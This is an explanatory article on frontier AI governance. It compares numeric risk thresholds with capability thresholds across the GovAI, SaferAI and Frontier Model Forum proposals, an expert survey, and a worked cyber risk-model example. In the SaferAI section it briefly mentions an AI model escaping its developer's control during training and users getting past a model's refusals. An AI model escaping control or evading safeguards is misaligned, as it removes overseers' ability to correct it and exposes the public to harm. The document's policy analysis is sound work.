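# Numeric risk thresholds behind AI capability thresholds: do they constrain them?

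## What are risk thresholds and capability thresholds, and why put one above the other?

A risk threshold is the most risk that a company, regulator or society will accept, defined by the likelihood of a harm and its severity. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI model's developer has to add safeguards, such as tighter security, access limits, refusals and monitoring. Both terms are used in the governance of frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available.

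Some researchers want developers and regulators to use the two kinds of threshold together. The risk threshold would guide where the capability thresholds are set and when they change, and only the capability thresholds would trigger obligations. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, and SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, have each proposed a version of this two-tier scheme. It is unclear whether the risk threshold constrains the capability thresholds, because a developer could publish a limit on risk and still choose its capability thresholds in some other way.

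### The terms

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Schuett, Choi and colleagues gave this definition to the 166 experts they surveyed for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025). It follows the wording of the EU's AI Act and of the risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute. An accident with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing 1,000 people would kill one person a year on average. A machine that reliably kills one person every year has the same average, yet many people would judge the rare disaster far worse. A threshold can reflect that judgement if it sets separate figures for likelihood and severity, but not if it only limits the average.

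The usual example of a risk threshold is the US Federal Aviation Administration's limit of one failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing per billion flight-hours. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) converts this to one such failure in about 114,000 years of flying by a single aircraft. Some industries set two thresholds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites the UK nuclear industry, where a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between two such thresholds, operators are commonly required to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

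As an example for AI, Campos and colleagues give a limit of 10% per year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They express the likelihood as a number and the severity as a scenario, a mix they propose as a short-term solution because severity is often hard to quantify.

A limit on risk also needs a baseline, and developers disagree about which one to use. Marginal risk is the increase in risk that a model causes over a stated baseline, such as the tools people already have. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic at that time measured a model's risk before safeguards against a fixed 2023 baseline, while Microsoft and Amazon considered what a model adds to whatever is currently available. The Forum, an industry body whose members include all three companies, concedes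 that a moving baseline can produce "risk creep", in which each new model adds too little risk to exceed the limit but the total keeps rising.

Capability thresholds describe what an AI system can do. The example in the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) is a system that can give clear instructions for synthesising highly lethal and transmissible pathogens. The example includes no probability or death toll. Evaluators can test for this ability by giving a model questions and tasks. Schuett and colleagues include the adequate safeguards in the threshold's definition, while other writers treat safeguards as the response to crossing it. Below, "capability threshold" means only the level of ability.

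A compute threshold, which is cruder still, is an amount of computation used to train a model. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, set its threshold at 10²⁶. Anyone with the training records can check how much compute a model used, and the developer knows this early. But more efficient training methods can produce a dangerous model below the threshold, and many harmless models exceed it. The Forum recommends compute thresholds only as an initial filter, and the experts in the survey largely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system poses unacceptable risk.

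### What each tier is good for

Risk thresholds let people argue about what they care about: how many deaths, how much damage, and how often. But risk is hard to measure for frontier AI. Aviation regulators had accident data and understood how aircraft fail. The Frontier Model Forum points out that frontier AI has little historical data, that it may fail in ways nobody has seen before, and that its effects depend on how people and institutions respond to it. Developers can test capabilities now, which is why the Forum calls capability thresholds an effective compromise between risk thresholds and compute thresholds, and why they became the most common kind in company frameworks. The Forum's preference deserves some caution, because its members will be bound by whichever thresholds are adopted and capability thresholds are easier to satisfy on paper. The wider field agrees with the Forum about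 the measurement problem, though. Schuett and colleagues asked respondents to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and the claim that a lack of reliable risk estimation methods makes risk thresholds hard to set and evaluate averaged 1.23.

Capability is a proxy for risk, but risk can change while capability stays the same. Suppose a model can explain how to synthesise a pathogen. Harm follows only if someone with bad intent gets access, gets past the refusals, obtains the materials, succeeds in the laboratory, and releases something that public health services fail to contain. Any of these steps can become easier or harder without changing the model's test score. Ziosi and colleagues argue that capability thresholds tend to leave out the threat landscape and other outside conditions. They add that once safeguards are no longer tied to a concrete harm scenario,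 it becomes difficult to justify them or to decide how strong they should be. Some harms, such as violations of fundamental rights, may never show up in a capability test.

Putting risk thresholds above capability thresholds is an attempt to get the benefits of both. It also separates the question of how much risk is acceptable, which depends on values, from the technical question of what level of capability would produce that much risk. These questions call for different people. A legislature or a citizens' panel can debate an annual chance of mass casualties, but not, sensibly, whether 60% on a virology test is too high. Campos and colleagues think that regulators should in principle set the limit through democratically legitimate processes. The survey respondents firmly rejected leaving thresholds to AI companies alone (−1.43) and preferred panels of stakeholders (1.08).

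Numbers can also hide a value judgement. This warning came up at a meeting of experts from AI, aviation and nuclear power, which the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD held at the AI Action Summit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of the meeting, reports that several participants also saw difficulty in translating between thresholds at different levels of abstraction, such as risk and capability.

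The main objection to two tiers is that if risk estimates are too poor to govern a release decision, it is not obvious why they should be good enough to place a capability threshold, since both rest on the same chain of guesses. A defender can answer that the developer makes the estimate once, in advance, with time to consult experts and leave a wide margin, rather than for every new model as a launch date approaches. Campos and colleagues stress that risk modelling (working out step by step how a model's abilities could lead to harm) and the setting of thresholds can happen before the final training run. How much this improves accuracy is an empirical question.

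### Direct and indirect use

To use a risk threshold directly, a developer or regulator compares it with a risk estimate for each decision. Suppose the limit is a 0.01% chance per year of a certain catastrophe, and the estimate for a new model is 0.04%. The developer then adds safeguards until the estimate falls below the limit, or does not release the model.

With indirect use, someone works out in advance which abilities, under which safeguards, would push the risk past 0.01%, and writes those abilities down as capability thresholds. Evaluators then test each new model against the capability thresholds, without having to estimate that model's risk. The 0.01% figure is used again when the thresholds are due for revision.

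Other safety-critical industries mostly estimate the likelihood and severity of accidents in a specific setting and compare the result directly with a criterion fixed beforehand. The estimates often use component failure rates that engineers have recorded for decades. US nuclear regulation is a partial exception because it has a layer of numeric goals above the working limits on plants. At the summit meeting, participants who doubted that AI could follow these industries cited its novelty and generality, and others replied that nuclear power was also new when people in that field began to discuss thresholds.

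Expert support for the indirect route is lukewarm. In the survey, which ran in September and October 2024, the statement that risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions averaged 1.22, while the statement that they should be used to set capability thresholds averaged only 0.56. The gap between the two routes may be smaller than it looks, because it is easy to agree that thresholds should "inform" decisions. Respondents were neutral on average (0.00) about a strict rule against deploying a system that exceeds the limit. Respondents outside the private sector leaned towards basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds (0.70), while private-sector respondents were about neutral (−0.08). Only around a fifth of the sample worked in the private sector, so this difference is weak evidence, but it matters because that sector would have to derive the capability thresholds.

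The Frontier Model Forum describes a further check, after a model has crossed a capability threshold, on whether its safeguards are good enough for release. It notes that some people call the standard for this check a "residual risk threshold". In practice the standard is a judgement in words, such as OpenAI's test of whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Because it involves no number, it is not a risk threshold in the sense used here.

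### The Seoul commitments

Much of the current practice goes back to the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where 16 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu.ai, signed voluntary commitments. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) contains the full text. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, setting out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

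The commitments let companies define thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the context of deployment or other relevant factors. A company can therefore meet the commitments with capability thresholds alone and never give a figure for acceptable risk. The commitments also say that companies should explain how they decided on their thresholds, and that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached them. These two conditions favor giving a figure, but a company can meet the first with a prose explanation and the second with a capability test.

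At the same summit, 27 nations made a similar promise to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The promise included agreeing on when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks without mitigation, so even the risk thresholds were described partly in terms of capabilities.

### When a risk threshold binds

A risk threshold is binding if a different number, or new evidence about the size of the risk, would move a capability threshold. Otherwise it is decorative. One respondent to the public consultation that accompanied the expert survey warned that a compute threshold set too high becomes "a decorative measure rather than a meaningful indicator of risk".

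Suppose a developer declares that it will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an AI-assisted attack that kills more than 1,000 people, and sets its biological capability threshold at "gives a novice working instructions". If the developer then tightens the limit to 1 in a million, but the capability threshold stays where it was and nobody at the company thinks it needs another look, the limit was not constraining the threshold. A binding limit would also require the developer to set the threshold at a lower level of ability if a careful trial found that novices with the model's help get much further in the laboratory than the developer had assumed.

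Capability thresholds come in coarse steps, so a small change in the risk threshold may not move them even in a sound scheme. The test therefore needs a change large enough to matter. It also covers only the link between the two kinds of threshold. If a developer compares risk estimates directly with its risk threshold before each release, that threshold constrains its decisions whether or not it affects the capability thresholds. A risk threshold that constrains decisions can still be far too lax.

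Outsiders can rarely run the experiment of changing the number, so they have to look for signs that it would make a difference:

1. The number exists in advance. If a developer settles on a figure after seeing how its new model performs, it can pick one that fits the result.
2. The developer shows the derivation, from the number through the risk model to the level of ability. The reviewers in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer only partial credit for defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, because the framework did not explicitly link its capability thresholds to that figure. Publishing a derivation is not conclusive, since a developer can choose the threshold first and reason backwards, but it lets others see which assumptions carry the weight.
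3. There is a trigger for revision. Some defined event, such as a new study of uplift (how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task), obliges the developer to redo the calculation. Without one, a threshold can outlive the evidence that justified it. Survey respondents strongly agreed that thresholds should be future-proof (1.47), a term that Schuett and colleagues take to mean frequently updated.
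4. Someone outside the developer can check the number, the derivation and the revisions. Of all 98 statements in the survey, the one that thresholds should be verifiable by external actors drew the highest agreement (1.56). Just behind it came the statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54), and respondents also expected companies to play down risks in order to stay under a limit (1.44).

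## What do the two-tier proposals ask developers to do?

In GovAI's proposal, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (June 2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung ask developers to define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. An account of the Seoul summit meeting, held a month earlier, has the same title but is a separate work. SaferAI's proposal, from February 2025, has the same outline but gives the developer much less freedom once it has stated its numeric risk thresholds.

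### GovAI: the number informs the threshold

Koessler and colleagues give an example of a risk threshold for cybercrime, in which a developer might promise that its system will raise the chance of a given amount of damage by no more than a given number of percentage points. They specify neither amount, so the example shows what form a threshold should take but not how much risk is too much. The threshold limits marginal risk, so a developer who adopted it would still have to choose a baseline to measure the increase from.

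The proposals' case for using both kinds of threshold is that risk thresholds are more principled and capability thresholds are easier to evaluate reliably. Suppose a developer sets its biological threshold at the point where a model can guide a novice through a synthesis, rather than earlier, where the model merely helps a trained biologist work faster. To justify that choice well, the developer would have to discuss how many people might try, how often they would succeed and how many others would die. It would then be reasoning about risk, even if it had not written down a risk limit.

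A written risk threshold also gives a company a common measure for its capability thresholds. Without one, nobody can tell whether its biology threshold tolerates ten times as much risk as its cyber threshold, and the company may spend its safety budget in the wrong place. Comparing the two requires an exchange rate between deaths and dollars, which people will dispute, but a company with two unrelated capability thresholds has already picked one without noticing. Campos and colleagues similarly argue that developers that state no risk limit still set one implicitly through the safeguards they choose, and that most outsiders cannot tell what it is.

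Koessler and colleagues recommend that developers base decisions mainly on capability thresholds because risk is hard to measure. A limit on estimated risk also gives developers an incentive to produce low estimates. And people disagree about how much risk is acceptable, so a published figure may start an argument that the developer cannot settle with more research.

Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them. If a risk estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred, a developer that moved its capability thresholds whenever the estimate changed would mostly be reacting to noise, and would sometimes weaken its precautions as a result. But using risk thresholds only to inform decisions also lets a developer leave a capability threshold unchanged when the estimated risk exceeds its limit. Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds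 should arguably play a more direct role if risk estimates become more reliable. Somebody would have to judge when the estimates are reliable enough, and a developer that finds the limit inconvenient has a reason to keep saying they are not.

The proposal recommends that regulators explore risk thresholds too, because they are ultimately the most legitimate actors to define them. Most of the people who would bear the harm are not the company's customers or shareholders, while the company profits from the release. A company can estimate what its model might do, but it has no special standing to decide how many strangers may be put in danger. Because no regulator had set a limit, the proposal has companies choose their own for now.

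### SaferAI: the number fixes the threshold

Campos and colleagues call the risk threshold a "risk tolerance", a level of risk that the developer commits not to exceed. The developer then translates it into measurable stand-ins. A key risk indicator (KRI) stands in for the level of risk, and the most important one is a model's score on a test of dangerous ability. A key control indicator (KCI) stands in for the strength of the safeguards, such as how many times a month users get past a model's refusals. The developer sets KRI and KCI thresholds in pairs, so that if a model reaches a KRI threshold, the safeguards must reach the matching KCI threshold.

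Their example, which they label fictional, uses Cybench, a set of hacking exercises for AI models. If a model reaches 60% on Cybench, the developer must maintain security level 3 (on a published scale of protection against theft of the model) to keep the risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. The 60% score is the capability threshold, and the 1% limit is the risk threshold behind it.

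Any two of the three quantities determine the third. If a developer knows its limit and its model's ability, it can work out the weakest safeguards it may use. If it knows its limit and the best safeguards it can build, it can work out how capable a model it may have. Campos and colleagues expect developers to be in the second position most of the time, because few safeguards exist against the most serious risks. The risk limit would then constrain the model's ability, since lowering the limit from 1% to 0.1% with the same safeguards would lower the ability permitted.

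A developer that cannot meet the required KCI threshold must pause development until it can, which is also stricter than a ban on release. Campos and colleagues point out that an aircraft becomes dangerous when it starts flying, while an AI model may cause harm during training, for instance by escaping its developer's control. They therefore want developers to test models repeatedly during training and after deployment, and to try as hard as an attacker would to bring out dangerous abilities.

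The two-tier proposals ask developers for KCIs for containment, deployment and assurance processes. Containment covers theft of the model and its escape if developers lose control of it. Deployment covers misuse by people with access. Assurance processes are methods that would show a model to be safe despite its dangerous abilities. Campos and colleagues note that no such method offered strong guarantees for language models as of early 2025, and they ask developers for a credible plan to create such methods. Read literally, the rule about pausing development would stop any developer whose model needed this kind of assurance before the methods existed. It is hard to imagine a company volunteering to stop while its competitors carried on.

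The proposals also address two weaknesses of capability thresholds used alone. Developers would monitor external KRIs, such as growing use of language models by cybercriminals, or new software that makes an existing model more useful to them. This would let the scheme respond when the world becomes more dangerous but the model stays the same. The risk limit would also still apply when a test becomes too easy. Cybench was a reasonable choice in early 2025, but *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) rejected it as an indicator because the best models already scored about 93%. A developer who had committed only to "60% on Cybench" would be left with a threshold that every leading model exceeds, while one who had committed to the 1% limit would need a new test but could use the limit to choose it.

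Campos and colleagues also describe the limit as a budget, which a developer can divide between capabilities according to expert advice, expected benefits and its own strategy. A company that wanted strong coding models could allocate more of the budget to cyber risk and less to everything else. This is sensible, but it lets the company choose who bears the risk. Victims of a cyberattack would probably not accept that lower biological risk makes up for it.

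Campos and colleagues would prefer regulators to set the limit. Until that happens, they want developers to set and document their own, consult the public, seek official guidance where it exists, and justify any significant departure from the norms of other industries, for example with a cost-benefit analysis. Justifying a departure is demanding because industries such as aviation accept so little risk.

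SaferAI's scheme depends on a risk model that connects a test score, a level of safeguards and an annual chance of harm. Two of these quantities are supposed to determine the third, but nobody could yet work it out with much confidence. Campos and colleagues concede that current methods cannot rigorously demonstrate that a given KCI threshold keeps risk below the limit, and that the field lacks a detailed understanding of how the harms would come about. A developer with a vague enough risk model could therefore satisfy SaferAI's rules and have nearly as much freedom as GovAI openly allows.

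In practice, developers fell well short of even the first step. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored Anthropic 25% on defining its KRI thresholds in numbers. It judged one threshold, on the acceleration of AI research, quite precise, though Anthropic had not said how it would measure this. The others had no numbers.

### The Frontier Model Forum: promising, later

The industry's position is that risk thresholds are a good idea but that it is too early to use them. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2025 brief describes them as the most direct link between risk and effects on society, and expects them to offer a more direct foundation for decisions "if and when robust estimation methods are available". Until then it recommends capability thresholds. The Forum also thinks that setting a risk threshold means discussing difficult trade-offs with people from across the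 AI lifecycle. GovAI would also have developers act on capability thresholds for now, but it wants them to state a numeric risk threshold today. The Forum doesn't ask for one, so its approach has no risk threshold above the capability thresholds.

The Forum's June 2025 report describes two kinds of threshold that "work in sequence". Enabling capability thresholds are abilities that could make extreme harm possible if the developer released the model without extra safeguards. Meta's example, for a scenario where someone builds a biological weapon, is "PhD level proficiency in biology". Once a model has crossed such a threshold, the developer uses acceptable training or deployment thresholds to decide whether its safeguards make further training or release safe enough.

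Neither the enabling capability threshold nor the acceptable deployment threshold is a risk threshold. The first is a capability threshold under another name. The second does concern risk, since judging it involves the model's abilities, the expected effect of the safeguards and society's resilience, but its criteria are stated in words, not numbers. Amazon asked whether safeguards "appropriately mitigate the risks" and Microsoft whether they "effectively reduce potential harms". Meta came closest to a scale by sorting models into moderate, high and critical risk, depending on whether it planned a closed release, a limited one or open weights (a model that anyone can download and run). It did not attach likelihoods to these categories.

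The order also matters. In the GovAI and SaferAI schemes, developers set the limit on risk first, and it helps to decide where the capability threshold goes. In the Forum's sequence, they judge risk only after a model has crossed the capability threshold. Even a careful developer could therefore never learn that the threshold was in the wrong place, because models that fall just short of it are not assessed at that stage. Putting a number on the later judgement would turn it into a risk threshold used directly, but the scheme would still not be two-tier.

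A numeric risk threshold combines a severity of harm with an acceptable likelihood, and safety frameworks already roughly describe the severity. The Forum says that they give priority to severe harm to many people or damage in the tens of billions of dollars, although developers share no standard definition. It cites the UK's National Risk Register, under which an event is catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds. The frameworks did not include the likelihood of such an event that a developer would accept.

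A criterion stated in words is also easier to relax when a competitor behaves badly. According to the Forum, OpenAI's framework allowed it to adjust its safeguard requirements if another company had released a similar system without comparable protections, provided that OpenAI acknowledged the change publicly, confirmed that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stayed more protective than the competitor. Anthropic had a similar provision, and Google wrote that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others did the same. These clauses are reasonable, because one company's restraint does little if another releases the same capability unprotected. But a fixed limit on total risk would require other companies to add less risk after a reckless release, while these clauses could let them add more.

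The Forum, an industry body, writes that deciding on acceptable trade-offs between risk and benefit requires inclusive public discussion and input from many stakeholders. Like GovAI and SaferAI, it holds that companies should not make the final decision, but all three leave the decision to companies in the meantime.

### What the surveyed experts thought

The white paper by Schuett and colleagues, published in August 2025, is the best evidence on whether people outside these organisations want such a scheme. Of the 379 people they invited, 166 took part. The invitees were 268 members of the expert network of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that hosts much international work on AI policy, and 111 AI researchers from outside that network. Academia, government, business and civil society each made up between a fifth and a quarter of the sample, and almost a third of respondents lived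 in the United States. About 130 to 140 people answered the questions most relevant here.

Of ten possible roles for different kinds of thresholds, respondents gave the least support to using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. They agreed much more strongly that a company should examine a system further before deployment if it exceeds a risk threshold (1.49 on the scale from −2 to 2). Threat models, meaning scenarios of who might use a model to do what harm, were the most popular way to justify a capability threshold, ahead of human uplift studies and risk thresholds.

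A threat model is a risk model that may have no numbers in it, so the respondents were not rejecting the idea of working back from harm to capability. They seem to have been unsure about the number. The statement that thresholds should be quantitative or semi-quantitative also had the highest neutral share of the 98 statements, with 32.2% neither agreeing nor disagreeing. The same doubt came up in the public consultation, where 13 of the 45 participants discussed thresholds based on probability and severity. One complaint was that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

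The survey also raises a problem for the interim arrangement that GovAI and SaferAI both accept. Respondents disagreed that companies alone should set thresholds for now, with governments taking over eventually (an average of −1.03). They disagreed more mildly that governments alone should set them (−0.42). The objection to companies deciding alone might not apply to SaferAI's version, since it requires public consultation. Respondents also disliked having a single threshold for unacceptable risk (−0.67), and preferred different risk thresholds for different harms. That preference fits poorly with one budget that a company can divide up as it likes.

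The survey may overstate support for thresholds. Schuett, who helped write it, also co-authored the GovAI proposal, and the white paper acknowledges that the questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable. Even so, support for the two-tier link was weak. The answers are also two years old and predate the first publicly reported models able to carry out a complete simulated network attack. Now that such models exist, people may feel differently about waiting for better estimates.

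### A 2026 attempt to apply the method

Anterola and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that companies word their thresholds too differently for outsiders to compare them. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold referred to additional expected harm "at severe scale", while OpenAI's described what the model can do, so the same model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anterola and colleagues therefore want a shared minimum that anyone can audit, with each company free to be stricter.

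They follow GovAI's second step, using risk modelling to inform where to set a capability threshold, and they use expected harm as the common unit. For cyber risk, this is the extra damage AI makes possible, in dollars per year. Expected harm is easy to add up and compare, but because it is an average, it hides the difference between rare disasters and steady losses. Their benchmark is the $1 billion figure in SB-53, California's frontier AI law. They acknowledge that the fit is imperfect, because the law's figure applies to a single incident and theirs is a yearly total.

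The capability threshold they propose for cyber risk is a set of rungs. The lowest is the ability to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network using at most 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes). The first models to do this were GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, both released in April 2026. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 in an early evaluation and 6 of 10 in a later one. To keep the result from depending on one lucky attempt, they count a model as reaching the rung only if the lower end of a statistical confidence interval is above zero. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success always puts the lower end above zero, so whether a model reaches the rung depends heavily on how many attempts it gets.

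The dollar benchmark did not determine this rung. Anterola and colleagues write that its justification "does not depend on the dollar calculation" and would stand if the harm figures changed. The rung marks the point where models went from never finishing the attack to sometimes finishing it, and they use the harm model to explain why that change matters. On the definition used here, the risk number is decorative for that capability threshold. This probably improves the proposal, because a company can't escape the threshold by disputing the dollar estimates.

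The risk number did not determine a threshold in the other two domains either. For biological risk, the paper found too little evidence to support any quantitative minimum, so the exercise only identified what was missing. For automated AI research, it based the threshold on whether a model breaks the trend in the rate of AI progress, not on expected harm. The paper's stated method was to derive thresholds from harm, but it set only two thresholds, and neither needs a harm estimate.

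The numeric limit has more effect on safeguards. Under Anterola and colleagues' central assumptions, a model that can complete the attack would stay below the $1 billion benchmark only if its developer cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of what unrestricted public access would allow. A $500 million benchmark would require about 0.74%. This is SaferAI's three-way relationship with the capability and the limit held fixed, and the limit clearly constrains safeguards here, since halving it halves the permitted exposure. The percentages rest on Anterola and colleagues' own placeholder assumptions, so they present the figures as targets for auditors, not as proof that any company's controls are good enough. Nobody has the power to carry out such audits yet, and SB-53 penalises a developer only for breaking its own framework.

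The table compares the four positions. The Forum proposed no number, so its entry describes its members' practice as of June 2025.

| | Who sets the number | Unit | How strictly it fixes the capability threshold | When safeguards fall short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI (Koessler and colleagues, 2024) | Companies for now; regulators are the most legitimate | Likelihood of a harm of stated severity, or the increase in it | Informs it; the developer may leave the threshold unchanged | The capability threshold and the developer's judgement decide; exceeding the risk number has no automatic consequence |
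| SaferAI (Campos and colleagues, 2025) | Regulators in principle; until then companies, after public consultation | Probability and severity per year; severity may be a described scenario | Determines it, once the safeguards are given | Development stops until the safeguards meet their threshold |
| Frontier Model Forum (2025) | Nobody yet; the Forum wants public discussion and many stakeholders | None; criteria in words | No link | The developer may restrict or pause training or release; some frameworks allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor lacked them |
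| Anterola and colleagues (2026) | Borrowed from California law | Expected extra damage in dollars per year (cyber only) | Does not fix the lowest rung; does fix how far access must be restricted | Public release would exceed the benchmark, but no body can enforce it |

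## How is a capability threshold worked out from a risk number?

To work out a capability threshold from a risk limit, a developer first decides which harm the limit covers, over what period and against what baseline. It then builds a risk model to find how capable an AI model can be while its estimated risk stays under the limit, given the planned safeguards. Finally, it picks a test result that marks that level of capability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler and colleagues) outlines most of this sequence. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed procedure for building the risk model and connecting it to test results.

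### Stating the limit

Suppose a developer will accept a rise of at most one percentage point in the yearly chance of a cyberattack that causes more than $500 million in damage. This example and all its figures are invented.

How strict a limit is depends on which attacks and what period it covers. A limit on one kind of attack should be lower than a limit on all attacks, because one kind accounts for only part of the total, and a monthly limit should be lower than a yearly one. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months may suit AI companies because it matches the business year, but they note that developing a biological weapon may take several years. A one-year limit could miss the harm from a project that an AI model had helped to start.

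The limit in the example is a rise in percentage points, not a percentage rise. Koessler and colleagues recommend this absolute form because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The developer also has to decide which effects count. Koessler and colleagues suggest it could include harm done by malicious users but leave out indirect effects, such as harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI.

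None of this determines how large the number should be, and copying other industries doesn't settle it. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of industries and countries in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

### Building the risk model

Murray and colleagues split the risk of misuse into four quantities: how many people or groups attempt an attack, how often each of them tries in a year, how likely an attempt is to get through every step, and how much damage a successful attack does. They first estimate these for a world without AI, relying heavily on historical rates and incident reports, and then estimate how each would change if attackers had an AI model. Each risk model covers one scenario, such as a criminal gang extorting money from a hospital. Their lists of attackers, targets and methods give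 560 combinations for cyberattacks, so they choose a small set to represent the rest.

If an attack needs several steps, the chances of the steps multiply. In the invented example, an attacker has a 20% chance of getting into a network. An attacker who gets in has a 25% chance of spreading through it, then a 20% chance of avoiding detection for long enough, and then a 10% chance of doing more than $500 million in damage. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

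If an attacker can try several routes, the step fails only if every route fails. If a deceptive email works 10% of the time and a software flaw works 11% of the time, an attacker who tries both gets in about 20% of the time (1 − 0.9 × 0.89). A risk model that omits a route therefore underestimates the risk. Anterola and colleagues warn about this for biological attacks, because someone may be able to obtain a pathogen in several ways.

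Steps can also depend on each other, since an attacker who is good at one is often good at the next. Murray and colleagues connect the steps in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event's probability depends on the events that lead to it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes the same tool for setting numeric cyber thresholds.

### The formula

The yearly chance of at least one successful attack is 1 minus the chance that every attempt fails. Without the AI model, it is:

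R₀ = 1 − (1 − p₀)ᴺ

Once the AI model is available, some attempts get help from it and others do not:

R(c, s) = 1 − (1 − p₀)ᵁ × (1 − p(c))ᴬ

The capability threshold is the highest capability at which the increase in risk stays within the limit:

C(s) = the highest c for which R(c, s) − R₀ ≤ L

The symbols mean:

- R₀: the baseline risk, meaning the yearly chance of at least one successful attack without the AI model.
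- N: the number of attempts a year without the AI model.
- p₀: the chance that an attempt succeeds without help from the AI model.
- c: the AI model's capability.
- p(c): the chance that an attempt succeeds with help from an AI model of capability c.
- s: the safeguards, which determine how many attempts get help (A) and how many do not (U). If the AI model attracts no new attackers, A + U = N.
- R(c, s): the yearly chance of at least one successful attack once the AI model is available.
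- L: the limit, meaning the largest increase in risk that the developer accepts.
- C(s): the capability threshold under those safeguards.

The formula treats the attempts as independent. It also assumes that a more capable AI model never reduces risk, although defenders use AI too. Anterola and colleagues make the same assumption in their main estimate, that giving the public access to an AI model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would cause an extra $67.9 billion of damage a year. If better defences cancel three-quarters of the extra harm from common attacks, such as phishing and ordinary malware, their estimate falls to $30.7 billion.

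### Working through the numbers

Suppose attackers make 20 attempts a year, each with a 0.1% chance of success, and no safeguards stop them from using the AI model. The developer can find the highest acceptable success rate in four steps:

1. Baseline risk: 1 − 0.999²⁰ = 0.0198, or about 2.0%.
2. Highest acceptable risk: 0.0198 + 0.01 = 0.0298.
3. Lowest acceptable chance that all 20 attempts fail: 1 − 0.0298 = 0.9702.
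4. Highest acceptable success rate per attempt: 1 − 0.9702^(1/20) = 0.00151, or about 0.151%.

The AI model may therefore raise an attacker's chance of success by about half, from 1 in 1,000 to roughly 1 in 660.

If the AI model raised the chance of getting into a network from 20% to 30%, the whole attack would succeed 0.15% of the time, just inside the limit. Raising the chance of spreading through the network from 25% to 37.5% would have the same effect. But an AI model that did both would bring the success rate to 0.225% and add about 2.4 percentage points to the yearly risk. A developer with a separate threshold for each ability could approve this model without noticing that it exceeds the limit. Murray and colleagues give one reason to build risk models as being that abilities that seem tolerable on their own may not be tolerable together.

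### From ability to a test score

Nobody can measure a 0.151% success rate by running a test, because the figure describes real attacks, so Murray and colleagues use expert judgement to connect test results to real attacks. They rank the tasks in a test by difficulty and choose about five of them. For each one, they ask experts how likely a given step of the attack would be to succeed if that were the hardest task the AI model could solve. An AI model counts as solving a task if it succeeds more than nine times out of ten. The experts answer separately, discuss their answers and then revise them. The researchers combine the final answers and fill in the values between the chosen tasks.

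In the invented example, a hacking test has 50 tasks ordered from easiest to hardest. To keep the example short, the experts judge the whole attack rather than each step. They estimate that it would succeed 0.11% of the time with help from an AI model that can solve every task up to task 10. For tasks 20, 30, 40 and 50, their estimates are 0.13%, 0.17%, 0.30% and 0.60%. A straight line between the estimates for tasks 20 and 30 reaches 0.151% at about task 25. The developer could then require more safeguards for any AI model that reliably solves tasks harder than task 25. A cautious developer would set the threshold lower, by a margin that depends on how much it trusts the estimates.

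The test can be a poor choice. Murray and colleagues want tests that researchers accept, that resemble the steps of the attack, and on which the best AI models still score well below the maximum. Campos and colleagues suggest starting from the harm instead. Experts would identify the hacking task an AI model would have to perform to add 10 percentage points to a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company. The test would consist of tasks chosen this way, so a score would indicate how much the model raises the risk of a real attack.

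SaferAI's fictional Cybench illustration pairs a 60% score with security level 3 but shows no such calculation. Campos and colleagues give no number of attempts, success rate or baseline, so readers can't check whether 60% follows from the 1% limit. It is also unclear whether the 1% covers total risk or only the risk the AI model adds. In the invented example above, the risk is already 2% before anyone uses AI, so a 1% limit makes sense there only for the added risk.

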